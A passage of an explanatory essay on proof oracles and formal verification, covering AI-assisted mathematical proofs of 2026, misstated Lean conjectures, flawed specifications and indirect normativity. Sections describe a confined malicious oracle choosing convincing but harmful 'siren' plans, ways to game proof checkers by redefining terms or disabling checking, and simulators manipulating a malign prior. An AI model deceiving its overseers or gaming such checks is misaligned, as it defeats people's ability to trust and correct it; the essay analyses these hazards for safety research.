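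ARIA cancelled the larger physical test without running it, citing the speed of AI progress, so none of this shows that proofs about physical systems don't work. But the best support for the reply to Bob now comes from software, where the code to be proved correct is already written in an exact language. A verified firewall would be worth having, though it would fall far short of the decisive achievement Bob demanded.

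### What followed from the proofs of 2026

In 2026 AI systems settled several famous mathematical questions, including the one Alice had picked as her example. These cases only partly test Bob's view, because nobody sealed the systems in a box, so people received proofs, explanations and unexpected theorems as well as verdicts.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November that he found with the company's AI model Claude. He chose the problem himself. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the problem had interested him since his student days, that he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

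The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after checking four things:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts had examined it there.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
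- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison programs.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

They ran the checkers on an inert copy, so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. This resembles the verifier in the dialogue, except that people kept the proof.

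The thermite version would have given mathematicians a 1. That would have had some value, because many papers derive consequences from the hypothesis, and those consequences are now theorems. But Williams (2026) noted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the conclusion surprised no mathematicians, who had widely assumed it for decades. They hoped to find new ideas in the argument, but it is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell how useful those ideas will be.

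People started trying to extract them at once. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge had released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The guide is unfinished and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright.

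An earlier attempt on the same problem had produced a result nobody asked for. Anthropic described how, in August, an employee who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, which says that all the relevant zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. In a second attempt, about 60 copies of Claude worked for a day and a half. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they did prove that at least 67.2% of those zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best figure of 41.6%. Two mathematicians at Anthropic validated the paper, two outside experts examined it, and Claude helped produce a Lean proof.

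Alice's last machine would have returned 0 here and discarded the discovery. So Bob was right that much of the value lies in finding the theorem, but a machine did that too. His worry about suggested theorems matters little in this case, because nobody will build an AI from a bound on the zeros of a function.

A refutation has the opposite effect from a proof, because results that assumed the statement lose their support. According to the 3SUM hypothesis, the number of steps needed to find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers grows as n to a power of at least 2. A similar hypothesis set the minimum power at 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places. Researchers had used both to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster than they already are. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted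 both by lowering the powers to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. For a list of a billion numbers, the lower power would save less than 2% of the steps even if the new method had no overhead, so practically all of the value is in what theorists now know to be possible.

AI also refuted two older conjectures. An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. A counterexample found with the AI model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, noted in July that this counterexample was extremely quick to check and that brute force would have been very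 unlikely to find it.

As Bob would have predicted, none of these results has visibly made AI safer. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is only weeks old, and nobody chose the questions to make AI safer. Williams reports that Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning about AI. He called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", so the proof mattered to him because a machine could help to produce it.

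### Whether a proof is a proxy for understanding

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. The problem is to determine whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down, with a smooth flow developing infinite speeds in a finite time. Tao (2026) had written a few days earlier that an answer would be interesting but would not radically change how people model the weather. Mathematicians wanted the methods they would have to develop to solve the problem. Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further advances.

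Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reported that OpenAI had fully formulated its result in Lean. According to Torres, a later paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. A valid Lean proof establishes the theorem, but readers of the written proof may be studying an explanation that nobody has checked.

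Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a joint declaration on 11 September. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, published the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The declaration describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new insight. Mathematicians then spent years simplifying the solution and connecting it to other work, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists argued that AI companies now produce solutions faster than anyone can do this work, and that treating problems as a benchmark harms the field.

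They agree with Bob that a verdict is worth little by itself, but they would want the opposite kind of machine, one that writes the long explanations people need to understand a proof. Such explanations are the sort of output that Alice's verifier and thermite were supposed to keep away from human readers. The risk is probably small for number theory, but it would be larger for a theory of how to build safe AI, which is the mathematics Bob cared about.

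The declaration had more than 7,200 signatories within five days. Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed with much of it but thought it treated one mathematical temperament as the correct one. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others want to understand in order to solve problems, and he thought it had been good to have both.

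He also gave an example of what a bare verdict leaves out. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's last theorem and began by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6, and this last difference is the same for all cubes. He found that taking repeated differences of nth powers also leads to a constant, 1 × 2 × … × n. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but he understood the subject much better when he later met it in class.

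*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains sharper criticism. In it, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, so machine-checked proofs give them more to build on. He called understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and compared solving hard problems to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge and now something GPS does for everyone. The comparison works for people who only need the result, but less well for researchers who don't yet know which result they need, which was the position Bob described at MIRI.

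M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters most but objected that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding output. He thought the medallists had missed a chance to press for a different system of rewards. In *If math is more than proof*, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson (2026) proposed one that would give academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have traditionally earned it for proving an open problem.

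## Why it is hard to turn a wish into a formal question

When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already examined its formal statement in Mathlib, so they could be confident that the proof answered the right question. Most wishes have no such statement, and an attempt to write one can fail in three ways. The statement may mean something other than what its author intended. There may be no known way to write the wish formally. Or the wish may be turned into an exact test that also accepts things nobody wants.

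### Statements that mean something else

Lean gives every division an answer, so 1/0 = 0. Subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. These conventions don't lead to contradictions, although they look like mistakes. The usual argument against dividing by zero relies on 1/0 times 0 being 1, but in Lean, multiplying by the divisor is only guaranteed to undo a division when the divisor isn't zero. Wayne, a writer on programming, notes that many theorem provers define 1/0 this way and that it is mathematically valid, although nearly all mathematicians use ordinary division for nearly everything.

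The convention that dividing by 0 gives 0 saves work. On Lean Zulip (2023), a forum for Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave the standard example, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c. If c is 0, both sides are 0, so the rule holds for all numbers and users can apply it without proving that c isn't 0.

However, somebody who forgets the conventions can easily write a theorem that is trivially true or trivially false. "Some number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics, but in Lean x = 0 satisfies it. Fermat's last theorem becomes false in Lean's natural numbers if its equation, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, is replaced with the seemingly equivalent aⁿ + bⁿ − cⁿ = 0. Then a = b = 1, c = 2 and n = 3 is a solution, because 1 + 1 − 8 = 0. A formal oracle would correctly answer that the statement is false, and a user who trusted the translation would conclude that Fermat was wrong.

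*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open problems, and includes a short example in which a solver must answer "1/2 × 2 = ?". The answer is 1 if the numbers are fractions, but 0 if they are natural numbers, because division then rounds down and 1/2 becomes 0. Unless the question's author specifies the kind of number beforehand, the solver also chooses what the question means.

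Contributors to the collection have corrected 291 misstatements. Nearly half misrepresented the source, for instance by leaving out a condition, and about a third came from overlooking how Lean represents numbers and other objects. One definition was meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + 3x + 1. But a Lean polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients beyond the highest power that appears are all 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials was automatically true.

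*A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists more defects in the same collection. One problem concerns the smallest triangle with its corners among a given set of points. The formal version let two corners be the same point, which gives a triangle of area 0, and counted some areas as negative.

Such errors survive review. An audit of 100 statements from the *Formal Conjectures* collection, drawn from those not labelled as open problems, found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand and most of the recent ones with AI tools, so the audit doesn't measure the error rate of AI translation alone.

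The risk of misstating a conjecture also depends on its subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports tests of AI models on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which a Gemini-based agent had translated into Lean. It describes the risk of misstatement as relatively low, because these conjectures generally need only whole numbers and elementary operations. A conjecture in a more technical field may depend on a long chain of definitions, and a mistake in any of them changes its meaning.

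### Correct answers to the wrong problem

Sometimes a formal question faithfully translates an informal one that was itself wrong. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of Paul Erdős's problems, commented in Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier version, which appeared in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. The proof did not seem to bear on the harder version, which came from the original paper.

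Bloom speculated that Erdős had miswritten the problem in 1997. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Tao noted that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Nobody noticed this until Aristotle found the solution within hours. The Lean statement also contained an unintended extra assumption, but the proof didn't use it.

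Problem 728, as published, has a trivial solution because one condition is missing. The task is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The sum a + b must exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n, and a and b must each be larger than some fixed fraction of n. The published version set no upper limit on the excess, so anyone can choose a = b = n, which makes both products n! × n!. The excess is then n, which is far more than log n when n is large.

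The problem is no longer trivial once the excess also has an upper limit. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) wrote up a proof that Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had found for a version with limits on both sides. Sothanaphan describes it as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system on its own.

Sometimes it isn't even clear which version of a question the author meant. Erdős problem 741 involves the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the proportion of all whole numbers that are in the set. For some sets this proportion never settles as one counts higher, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density, the highest and lowest levels it keeps coming back to. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI agent disproved the first part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density,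 while the version for lower density is still open. The answer to that part therefore depends on which density Erdős meant.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues measured how often an AI system answers the wrong question. In December 2025 they ran a Gemini-based research agent on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. The agent wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and human experts judged 63 of them technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős intended, and the researchers found existing solutions in the literature for eight of those 13.

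Most of the other 50 went wrong because a technical term had more than one accepted meaning and the agent, which hadn't received the website's definitions, chose a different meaning from the website's. In some cases the website or Erdős had left something out. The website copied Problem 75 accurately from a paper in which Erdős had misstated it. Feng and colleagues pointed out that formal verification would not have helped with any of these errors.

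Fifty out of 63 is a much higher proportion than 14 out of 100. The two samples aren't directly comparable, but one reason to expect a gap is that a misstated or misread problem is often much easier than the real one. A system that tries hundreds of hard problems will therefore succeed disproportionately on those that were misstated or misread. A user who asks an oracle to prove anything it can from a long list should expect the same.

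The best protection is probably to test the statement before relying on it. The maintainers of the *Formal Conjectures* collection regularly run automatic provers on it and find that most of the resulting proofs and disproofs reveal misstatements. They also add simple test statements whose answers they know. Somebody unsure about the formal version of Fermat's last theorem could first ask for a proof of the case n = 3, which mathematicians have known to be true for centuries. The version with the subtraction would fail at once. But such tests only catch errors that affect cases people already know the answer to.

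### Designing a fusion power plant

Before people can test a formal statement, they need to have one, and many useful requests don't. One of the readers who discussed Aaronson's genie asked for blueprints for a practical fusion reactor. To put this request to a formal oracle, somebody would have to write a program that reads a design and accepts or rejects it. At a minimum, the program would need:

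- *A model of the physics.* It has to predict how the hot fuel, the magnets and the walls will behave over decades, including walls made of materials that nobody has yet exposed to those conditions for that long.
- *A definition of "working".* The plant might have to deliver 500 megawatts to the grid, after powering its own magnets and pumps, for 80% of the hours in 30 years.
- *Costs.* Every part needs a price, including parts that no factory makes.
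- *Safety limits.* Somebody has to decide how much radiation the neighbours may receive, and which accidents, earthquakes and attacks the plant must survive.

If the user leaves out a requirement, the oracle may return a design that fits the request but isn't what the user wanted. A request for the cheapest plant whose energy comes from nuclear fusion might produce a solar farm, because fusion powers the Sun. If the user then requires fusion on the site, the cheapest answer might be a gas-fired power station with a small experimental fusion device. The user can fix both mistakes by reading the design and adding a condition.

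Errors in the physics model are harder to fix this way. If the simulation's rounding errors create a little energy whenever a magnetic field changes quickly, a search for the most efficient reactor will favour designs that change their fields quickly. These would look excellent in the simulation, and a reader might not see anything wrong with them. A model accurate enough for the designs engineers normally consider may fail badly on the strange ones an unlimited search will find.

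Dalrymple and colleagues' advice to exaggerate possible effects worked for the water tank and would help here too. A simulation that overstates the heat on the walls will reject some good designs but pass fewer bad ones. But whoever writes the model has to know which errors are dangerous and in which direction to exaggerate.

The list also contains choices that physics cannot settle. Someone has to weigh a cheaper plant against a slightly higher risk to its neighbours, and two competent engineers might choose differently. A formal oracle would answer either engineer's question correctly, but it would not tell them which question was the right one to ask.

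### Specifications for software

Software avoids much of this difficulty because a program's inputs and outputs are already exact, so defining sorting doesn't require simulating a physical system such as a plasma. But people still make mistakes in writing the specification, which is a separate task from proving that a program meets it. The earlier specification for sorting required the output to contain the same numbers as the input and to be in order. If the author forgets the first requirement, a proof checker will confirm that a program that always returns an empty list is correct, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order.

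A specification can also be too strict. A good one has to accept every right output as well as reject every wrong one. If a sorting specification requires each number to be *smaller* than the next, no program can satisfy it on a list that contains 5 twice.

Two benchmarks from 2025, Verina and CLEVER, score AI models on writing specifications in Lean separately from proving programs correct. In CLEVER, a model reads an English description and writes a formal specification. The specification counts as correct only if it is provably equivalent to a hidden one written by people. The test is demanding because a specification that omits one requirement isn't equivalent to the full one, even if the same ordinary program satisfies both.

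Some benchmarks grade an AI's specification against a hidden reference that somebody has already written. Scores on them are weak evidence of how well the AI would handle harder requests, such as specifying a fusion plant. Nobody has a reference specification for a fusion plant, and anyone who did would not need help writing one. For a new request, a user can read the AI's specification, try examples and ask a second AI to write its own version for comparison. If the two versions disagree about some input, at least one is wrong, but they may also agree because both models made the same mistake.

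### Tests that accept the wrong thing

A test can be exact and still accept answers its designers didn't want. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a benchmark called HorizonMath, which includes problems that ask for an exact formula for some number. A program accepts a formula if its result matches the known value to high precision. A solver could pass by typing in the digits instead of finding a formula, so the benchmark also relies on a language model's inexact judgment to reject such answers.

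Proof checkers are much harder to fool, but they still need safeguards. A submission might redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial, or switch off the part of Lean that checks the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom catch both tricks with checks like those on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A submission that passes is almost certainly a real proof.

Nothing similar exists for a plan to deal with climate change, so people would have to judge it. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz objected that the plans people find convincing would not necessarily work. He later changed his example to a fusion plant that had to meet limits on efficiency and safety, but thought people would still be poor at checking it.

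A search for a design that convinces the judges could return a bad one almost every time. Suppose the search covers 10¹⁸ possible designs. If one in 10¹² is good, there are a million good designs. If one in 10⁶ is bad but convinces the judges, there are 10¹² bad designs that convince the judges. If the judges also accept all the good designs, and the search returns an accepted design at random, it will return a bad one about 999,999 times in a million.

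A larger search wouldn't improve these odds, because it would find more of both kinds in the same proportion. Better judges would improve them, but judges who learned to catch 99.9% of the bad designs that used to convince them would still accept about 1,000 bad designs for every good one. They would need to catch all but one in a million to make the odds even.

These numbers are invented, and engineers don't normally face anything like them. An engineer tries to build a plant that works and then to convince a safety board, so her proposals are much better than a random sample of convincing ones. The calculation applies when a system searches directly for proposals the board would approve.

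Feng and colleagues' study offers a modest real comparison. Their agent included an AI verifier, which passed 212 of the 700 proposed solutions. Human mathematicians could definitively judge 200 of these, and found that only 13 correctly solved the intended problem. Among those 200, the verifier had accepted about 14 unsuitable answers for every suitable one, although nobody had designed the answers to deceive it.

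Armstrong imagined a malicious AI, confined like an oracle, that designs possible future worlds for people to inspect. It must describe each world honestly, but it can choose which ones to show. So it looks for a "siren world", which seems irresistible to anyone who examines it but contains terrible suffering in details too complicated for the inspectors to reach.

A search through every possible world will find siren worlds, if they are possible, even without a malicious AI. Armstrong thought they might be rarer than truly good worlds, since they need extra machinery to hide what is wrong. He worried more about "marketing worlds", which hide no deliberate evil but rank highest because everything in them serves to impress the inspector. For example, their inhabitants might spend all day announcing that they are happy, which people who are actually happy don't do.

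The most impressive world is not necessarily a bad one. If looking good and being good were unrelated among the acceptable worlds, the top-ranked world would be no worse on average than one picked at random. Armstrong's argument works only if impressing the inspector uses up resources or freedom that would otherwise go towards making the world good. This is plausible for the inhabitants who have to keep announcing their happiness, but it is unclear how strong the effect would be in general.

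### Searching less and asking for objections

Armstrong's main remedy was to search less thoroughly and accept something good enough. Whether this works depends on whether good designs or fakes are rarer. With the earlier numbers reversed, one design in a million is good and one in 10¹² is a fake that looks better than any good design. A search of 10¹⁴ designs will contain about 100 fakes, and a user who takes the most impressive design will get one of them. A random sample of ten million will contain about ten good designs, and only about one sample in 100,000 will include a fake.

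With the original numbers, the smaller search achieves nothing. Ten million designs would include about ten convincing fakes and almost certainly no good design.

The same disagreement came up in the comments on *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*. A reader raised siren worlds as an objection to defining a good AI as one that creates a world people would approve of after studying it. The author replied that siren worlds are probably uncommon and "only arise under intense optimization pressure", so any decent way of restraining the search should make them irrelevant. This is reasonable for requests with many good answers. But people would want an oracle mainly for problems they couldn't solve themselves, where good answers are likely to be rare and convincing bad ones may not be.

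Armstrong also suggested having people pick 25 important yes-or-no decisions and limiting the search to the 2²⁵ possible combinations, about 33 million. For a fusion plant, engineers might choose between two kinds of magnet, two coolants and so on. If sensible people chose the options, a much larger share of the combinations should be good than in a random sample, and few should be elaborate deceptions. Armstrong added the condition that no option may itself be designed to win the judges' approval. However, the search can't find an idea the engineers didn't include.

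Stephens-Davidowitz instead suggested following the first question with a second: is there an argument that would convince us that this plan is a really bad idea? If the argument is that a particular weld will crack after six months, engineers can test the weld. A flaw that takes years to find may take an afternoon to check once somebody has pointed it out, so the second question could make the judges much better. In the original example, though, even if the objections exposed 999 out of every 1,000 convincing fakes, there would still be 1,000 bad designs for each good one.

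The wording of the second question also causes a problem, because it asks for an argument that would *convince* people. People can presumably be persuaded to reject a good design as well as to accept a bad one. If a misleading but persuasive objection exists for nearly every plan, the answer will nearly always be yes and the user will learn very little. Asking only for objections that an experiment or a calculation can confirm avoids most of this problem, but it excludes flaws that nobody can demonstrate in advance, such as a plan's harm to politics fifty years later.

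Stephens-Davidowitz suspected that even with these techniques, an oracle working against its users would be far more likely to produce a dystopia than a utopia. Such an oracle would choose which accepted plan to return, so one convincing fake among a billion good plans would be enough. If people asked it for the best objection to a plan, it could reply that there isn't one, which is the answer they have no way to check.

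## Asking what people would conclude after long reflection

A request for a good fusion plant needs a definition of "good" that nobody knows how to write. A user could avoid writing one by referring to a person's judgment instead, for example by asking for the design that a particular engineer would choose if she had centuries to compare the candidates. She would weigh the cost against the risk to the neighbours, so the user would only have to specify the engineer and the conditions in which she thinks.

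Bostrom called this approach indirect normativity. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of specifying an AI's values as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked out several versions of the approach.

### Considered judgment

The answer to one question usually depends on the answers to others. For example, how long a flight will take depends on the weather and the crew, and how good the crew is depends on each of its members. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano therefore imagines a person who can look up the answer to every related question before answering the original one.

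Questions and answers are computer files of up to a gigabyte each. The person receives a question Q and has a few days to answer it. They can write programs, run experiments and consult friends. They can also use a function J, which takes any question file and immediately returns an answer. R[J] maps each question to the answer the person would write with J's help. For each question, everything else stays the same, as if the same few days happened again.

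The person can always copy J's answer, so R[J] should be at least as good as J. If J = R[J], further thought would not change the answer, and J reflects the person's *considered judgment*.

Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from some chess position. If it is White's turn, the person lists the legal moves, perhaps 30 of them, and asks J about the position after each. The answer is yes if White can force a win after at least one of them. If it is Black's turn, the answer is yes only if White can force a win after every legal move. If the game is already over, the person can see the result on the board without asking J.

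If J = R[J], this method makes J answer such questions perfectly. The person is right about finished games whatever J returns, and J gives the same answers as the person, so J is also right about them. That makes the person right about positions one move from the end, so J is right about those too. The same reasoning extends back to the opening without anyone having to understand chess strategy.

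The argument fails if positions can repeat, because two positions might each count as a win only because the other does. Christiano noted that the person has to watch for such loops. One remedy is to include in each question the number of moves left before a compulsory draw, so that no question leads back to itself.

It isn't obvious that any J satisfies J = R[J]. A contrary person might answer one yes-or-no question with the opposite of J's answer, so no fixed answer works. But a J that answers at random can work, because if it returns "yes" half the time, the contrary person also writes "yes" half the time.

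Christiano used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a randomised J of this kind always exists. According to the theorem, any continuous map from a solid ball to itself leaves at least one point in place, and the same is true for other shapes without holes or dents. There are finitely many possible files, so a randomised J is a finite table of probabilities, and the set of all such tables has a suitable shape. A small change to the table makes only a small change to what the person is likely to write, so R is continuous and leaves some table unchanged. A self-fulfilling forecast is also a fixed point.

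The theorem doesn't guarantee that there is only one fixed point, or that any of them is good. If the person always copied J's answer, every J would satisfy the equation.

Christiano gave an example of how powerful a fixed point can be. Somebody who wants the best design for a rocket searches for a while, then asks J the very question they are trying to answer, and adopts J's design if it is better than theirs. Suppose their own search finds the best design with probability 1/100, and J returns it with probability q. They end up with the best design unless both fail, so

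q = 0.01 + 0.99q

and the only solution is q = 1. The same would be true if the search succeeded once in a billion attempts.

He also called this approach dangerous. The person adopts whichever design *seems* better. If the search has any chance of producing a worthless design that seems better than all the others, then by the same equation, that design is certain to result. Relying on considered judgment can therefore lead to the same problem as Armstrong's marketing worlds, even if nobody intends to deceive.

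### A predictor that stands in for the person

Nobody has a J to consult, so Christiano proposed using a very good predictor in its place. The system adds each new question to a log of past questions and answers, then uses the predictor to predict the answer that would follow. If the log always shows what the person wrote with the system's help, and the predictions are perfect, the system's answers are the person's considered judgment.

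The person doesn't have to answer every question. In 99% of cases, the system only predicts their answer. In the other 1%, the person spends a few days on a practice question, and the result is added to the log.

In Christiano's first version, the practice questions were random strings of bits. Nearly all such strings are meaningless, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and still be wrong about every question anyone would want to ask. The person answering would also have trouble, because someone who tossed 100,000 coins and found that they spelled out a sensible question about scientific method would suspect something odd and might not answer normally.

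His second version draws the practice questions from the kinds people really ask. The 1% of cases then go as follows:

1. The system answers the user's question as usual.
2. The predictor generates a practice question, which is a guess at what somebody might ask.
3. The person answers the practice question, consulting J as often as they like.
4. The system picks at random one of the questions that J answered in step 1 or step 3, and tosses a coin. On heads, it adds the practice question and the person's answer to the log. On tails, it adds only the question it picked, with a marker that shows it is an example of what people ask.

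The second kind of entry matters because J has to answer more than the users' questions. Someone working on a question about flight times will ask J about crews, and someone working on that second question will ask about psychology. All of these questions can enter the log, so the predictor is trained on the same mixture that J has to answer.

Even so, an imperfect predictor would be reliable only on average. It could be wrong every time about a kind of question that comes up once in a million, with almost no effect on its overall record. Questions about an unprecedented decision are likely to be both rare and important.

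### Defining a person by a short program

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, had earlier tried to include the person in a purely mathematical goal, without needing anyone to answer practice questions. As far as he knew, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

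The discussion *What is paul-boxing?* describes the proposal in two parts. First, researchers put a person in a box, record everything that goes in and comes out, and define the person as the simplest model that fits the record. Then they define the goal as whatever this model would eventually conclude in a favourable environment, with a computer and plenty of time. *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea by defining a person's utility for a possible world as how good they would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

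A blog essay, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, compares this to defining a number as "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰". The definition is exact, although nobody could count them all. Mathematicians can still estimate the number very closely from a formula, and an AI might similarly work out roughly what the person would conclude without carrying out the reflection. *The formal goal is a pointer* defends this kind of plan on the grounds that a goal only has to point to people's values, which a sufficiently capable AI would learn anyway while learning about the world.

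Christiano later doubted that an AI could reason about such an abstract definition. He also worried about relying on hypothetical people whose lives would be very different from any real person's.

The plan does avoid one well-known difficulty. Mindermann and Armstrong showed in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that researchers can't work out what an irrational person wants just from the simplest explanation of their behaviour. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or may have lost on purpose. Christiano's model only has to predict behaviour, because the person inside it separates values from mistakes.

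The blog essay's main objection is that the setup hides moral choices in technical ones. One such choice is whether the simulated person should ever be hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at thinking, but knowing how it feels may be part of why they care about others. Somebody also has to choose the person, their age, their surroundings and how long they think. The essay concedes that a person's moral views might eventually stop changing. If people who started from very different positions all settled on the same views, these choices would matter little, but nobody knows whether that would happen.

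Christiano (2011) had already described an earlier obstacle in *Hazards for formal specifications*. "Simplest" here means the shortest program, as in Kolmogorov complexity. If the universe began in a simple state and follows simple laws, the shortest program that reproduces the record may simulate the entire universe and then read off what happened in one box. Such a program computes what did happen instead of modeling a person, so there is no obvious way to give it a new question or a thousand years to think.

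The program might also describe somebody else simulating the experiment. A simulator with far more computing power could reproduce the person's recorded behaviour exactly, and then decide what "the person" does next. If the simulator knew that people were using the program to define their goals, it would have a reason to interfere. Changing the measure of simplicity might remove some of these hazards, but Christiano saw no general solution.

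He was less worried that a brain might be too delicate to specify. A slightly faulty simulation makes bad predictions, so checking it against the record quickly rules it out. But no such check can rule out a program that matches the record perfectly and misbehaves only afterwards.

### The dispute over malign priors

Christiano later extended the second hazard from the definition of a person to prediction in general. A *prior* is the weight a predictor gives each hypothesis before it receives any data. In the Solomonoff prior, an ideal of perfect prediction, the hypotheses are all the programs that could have produced the data. Each additional bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program 20 bits longer than another gets about a millionth of the weight. A program's running time doesn't affect its weight.

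Xu (2020) set out Christiano's argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, using the example of predicting what somebody will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, or the Earth, or our universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The room and the Earth are complicated to describe, but a whole universe may need only a few laws and a simple starting state.

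Xu's stand-in for such a universe was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. He guessed that the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading off the output would take between 10 and 1,000 bytes. He estimated that data showing that somebody was using the prior for an important decision would contain about a million bytes of information. The description of the universe would therefore be a small part of any program that fitted the data.

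The inhabitants of that universe might want to influence ours. They could predict our data accurately until people relied on the prior for something important, such as choosing which program to run next, and then change the prediction to suit themselves. The program doesn't have to include extra code for this strategy, because the inhabitants think of it themselves.

They also don't need to predict well in every universe. If they care about only one universe in a million, they can ignore the rest and give that one a million times the weight, which is equivalent to making the program 20 bits shorter.

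Michael Cohen, who works on the theory of safe AI, disagreed in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. He argued that the rules by which a Turing machine writes its output are separate from the rules that run the simulated world, so the inhabitants can't see the output or learn which features of their world affect it. Their only clue is that their world is still running, which suggests that its output has been accurate so far. Most of them would want to keep the output accurate, since a false prediction might end the simulation.

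Christiano replied that honest programs have the same handicap. A program that simulates our universe also has to single out one camera or keyboard from everything else in it, and the people who made that device weren't trying to make it easy to find. A civilisation that was trying could build a quadrillion cameras, or write its message in star-sized clumps of matter, and use many such channels at once. He conceded that such a civilisation would live later, in a more crowded universe where any one thing is harder to single out, but he thought this mattered much less.

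The two sides mostly disagree about which program is longer. Cohen thought a program would need many more bits to contain inhabitants who act on what would be, for them, a wild guess. Christiano thought picking out an ordinary camera would take even more bits. Neither could calculate the number of bits involved.

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so, strictly speaking, nobody living inside a program can use it or simulate anyone who does. They could at most study approximations, and it isn't clear that the argument still holds for approximations.

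Cole Wyeth had been a sceptic, but partly changed his mind in 2025. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he explained that the Solomonoff prior doesn't assume that the predictor is a physical object in the world it predicts. Under the prior, the data could just as well come from inside a star. A hypothesis that models the world directly, without simulators, therefore has to use bits to specify that the data come from an inhabited planet. Simulators who want to influence decisions would look only at inhabited planets, so the hypothesis that they are producing the data needs fewer bits to specify this.

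Wyeth still listed many things that would all have to be true. The other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and contain enough computing power to run many simulations. Its inhabitants must also care very much about universes they will never see. Each important moment that passes without interference counts against the hypothesis. He guessed that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

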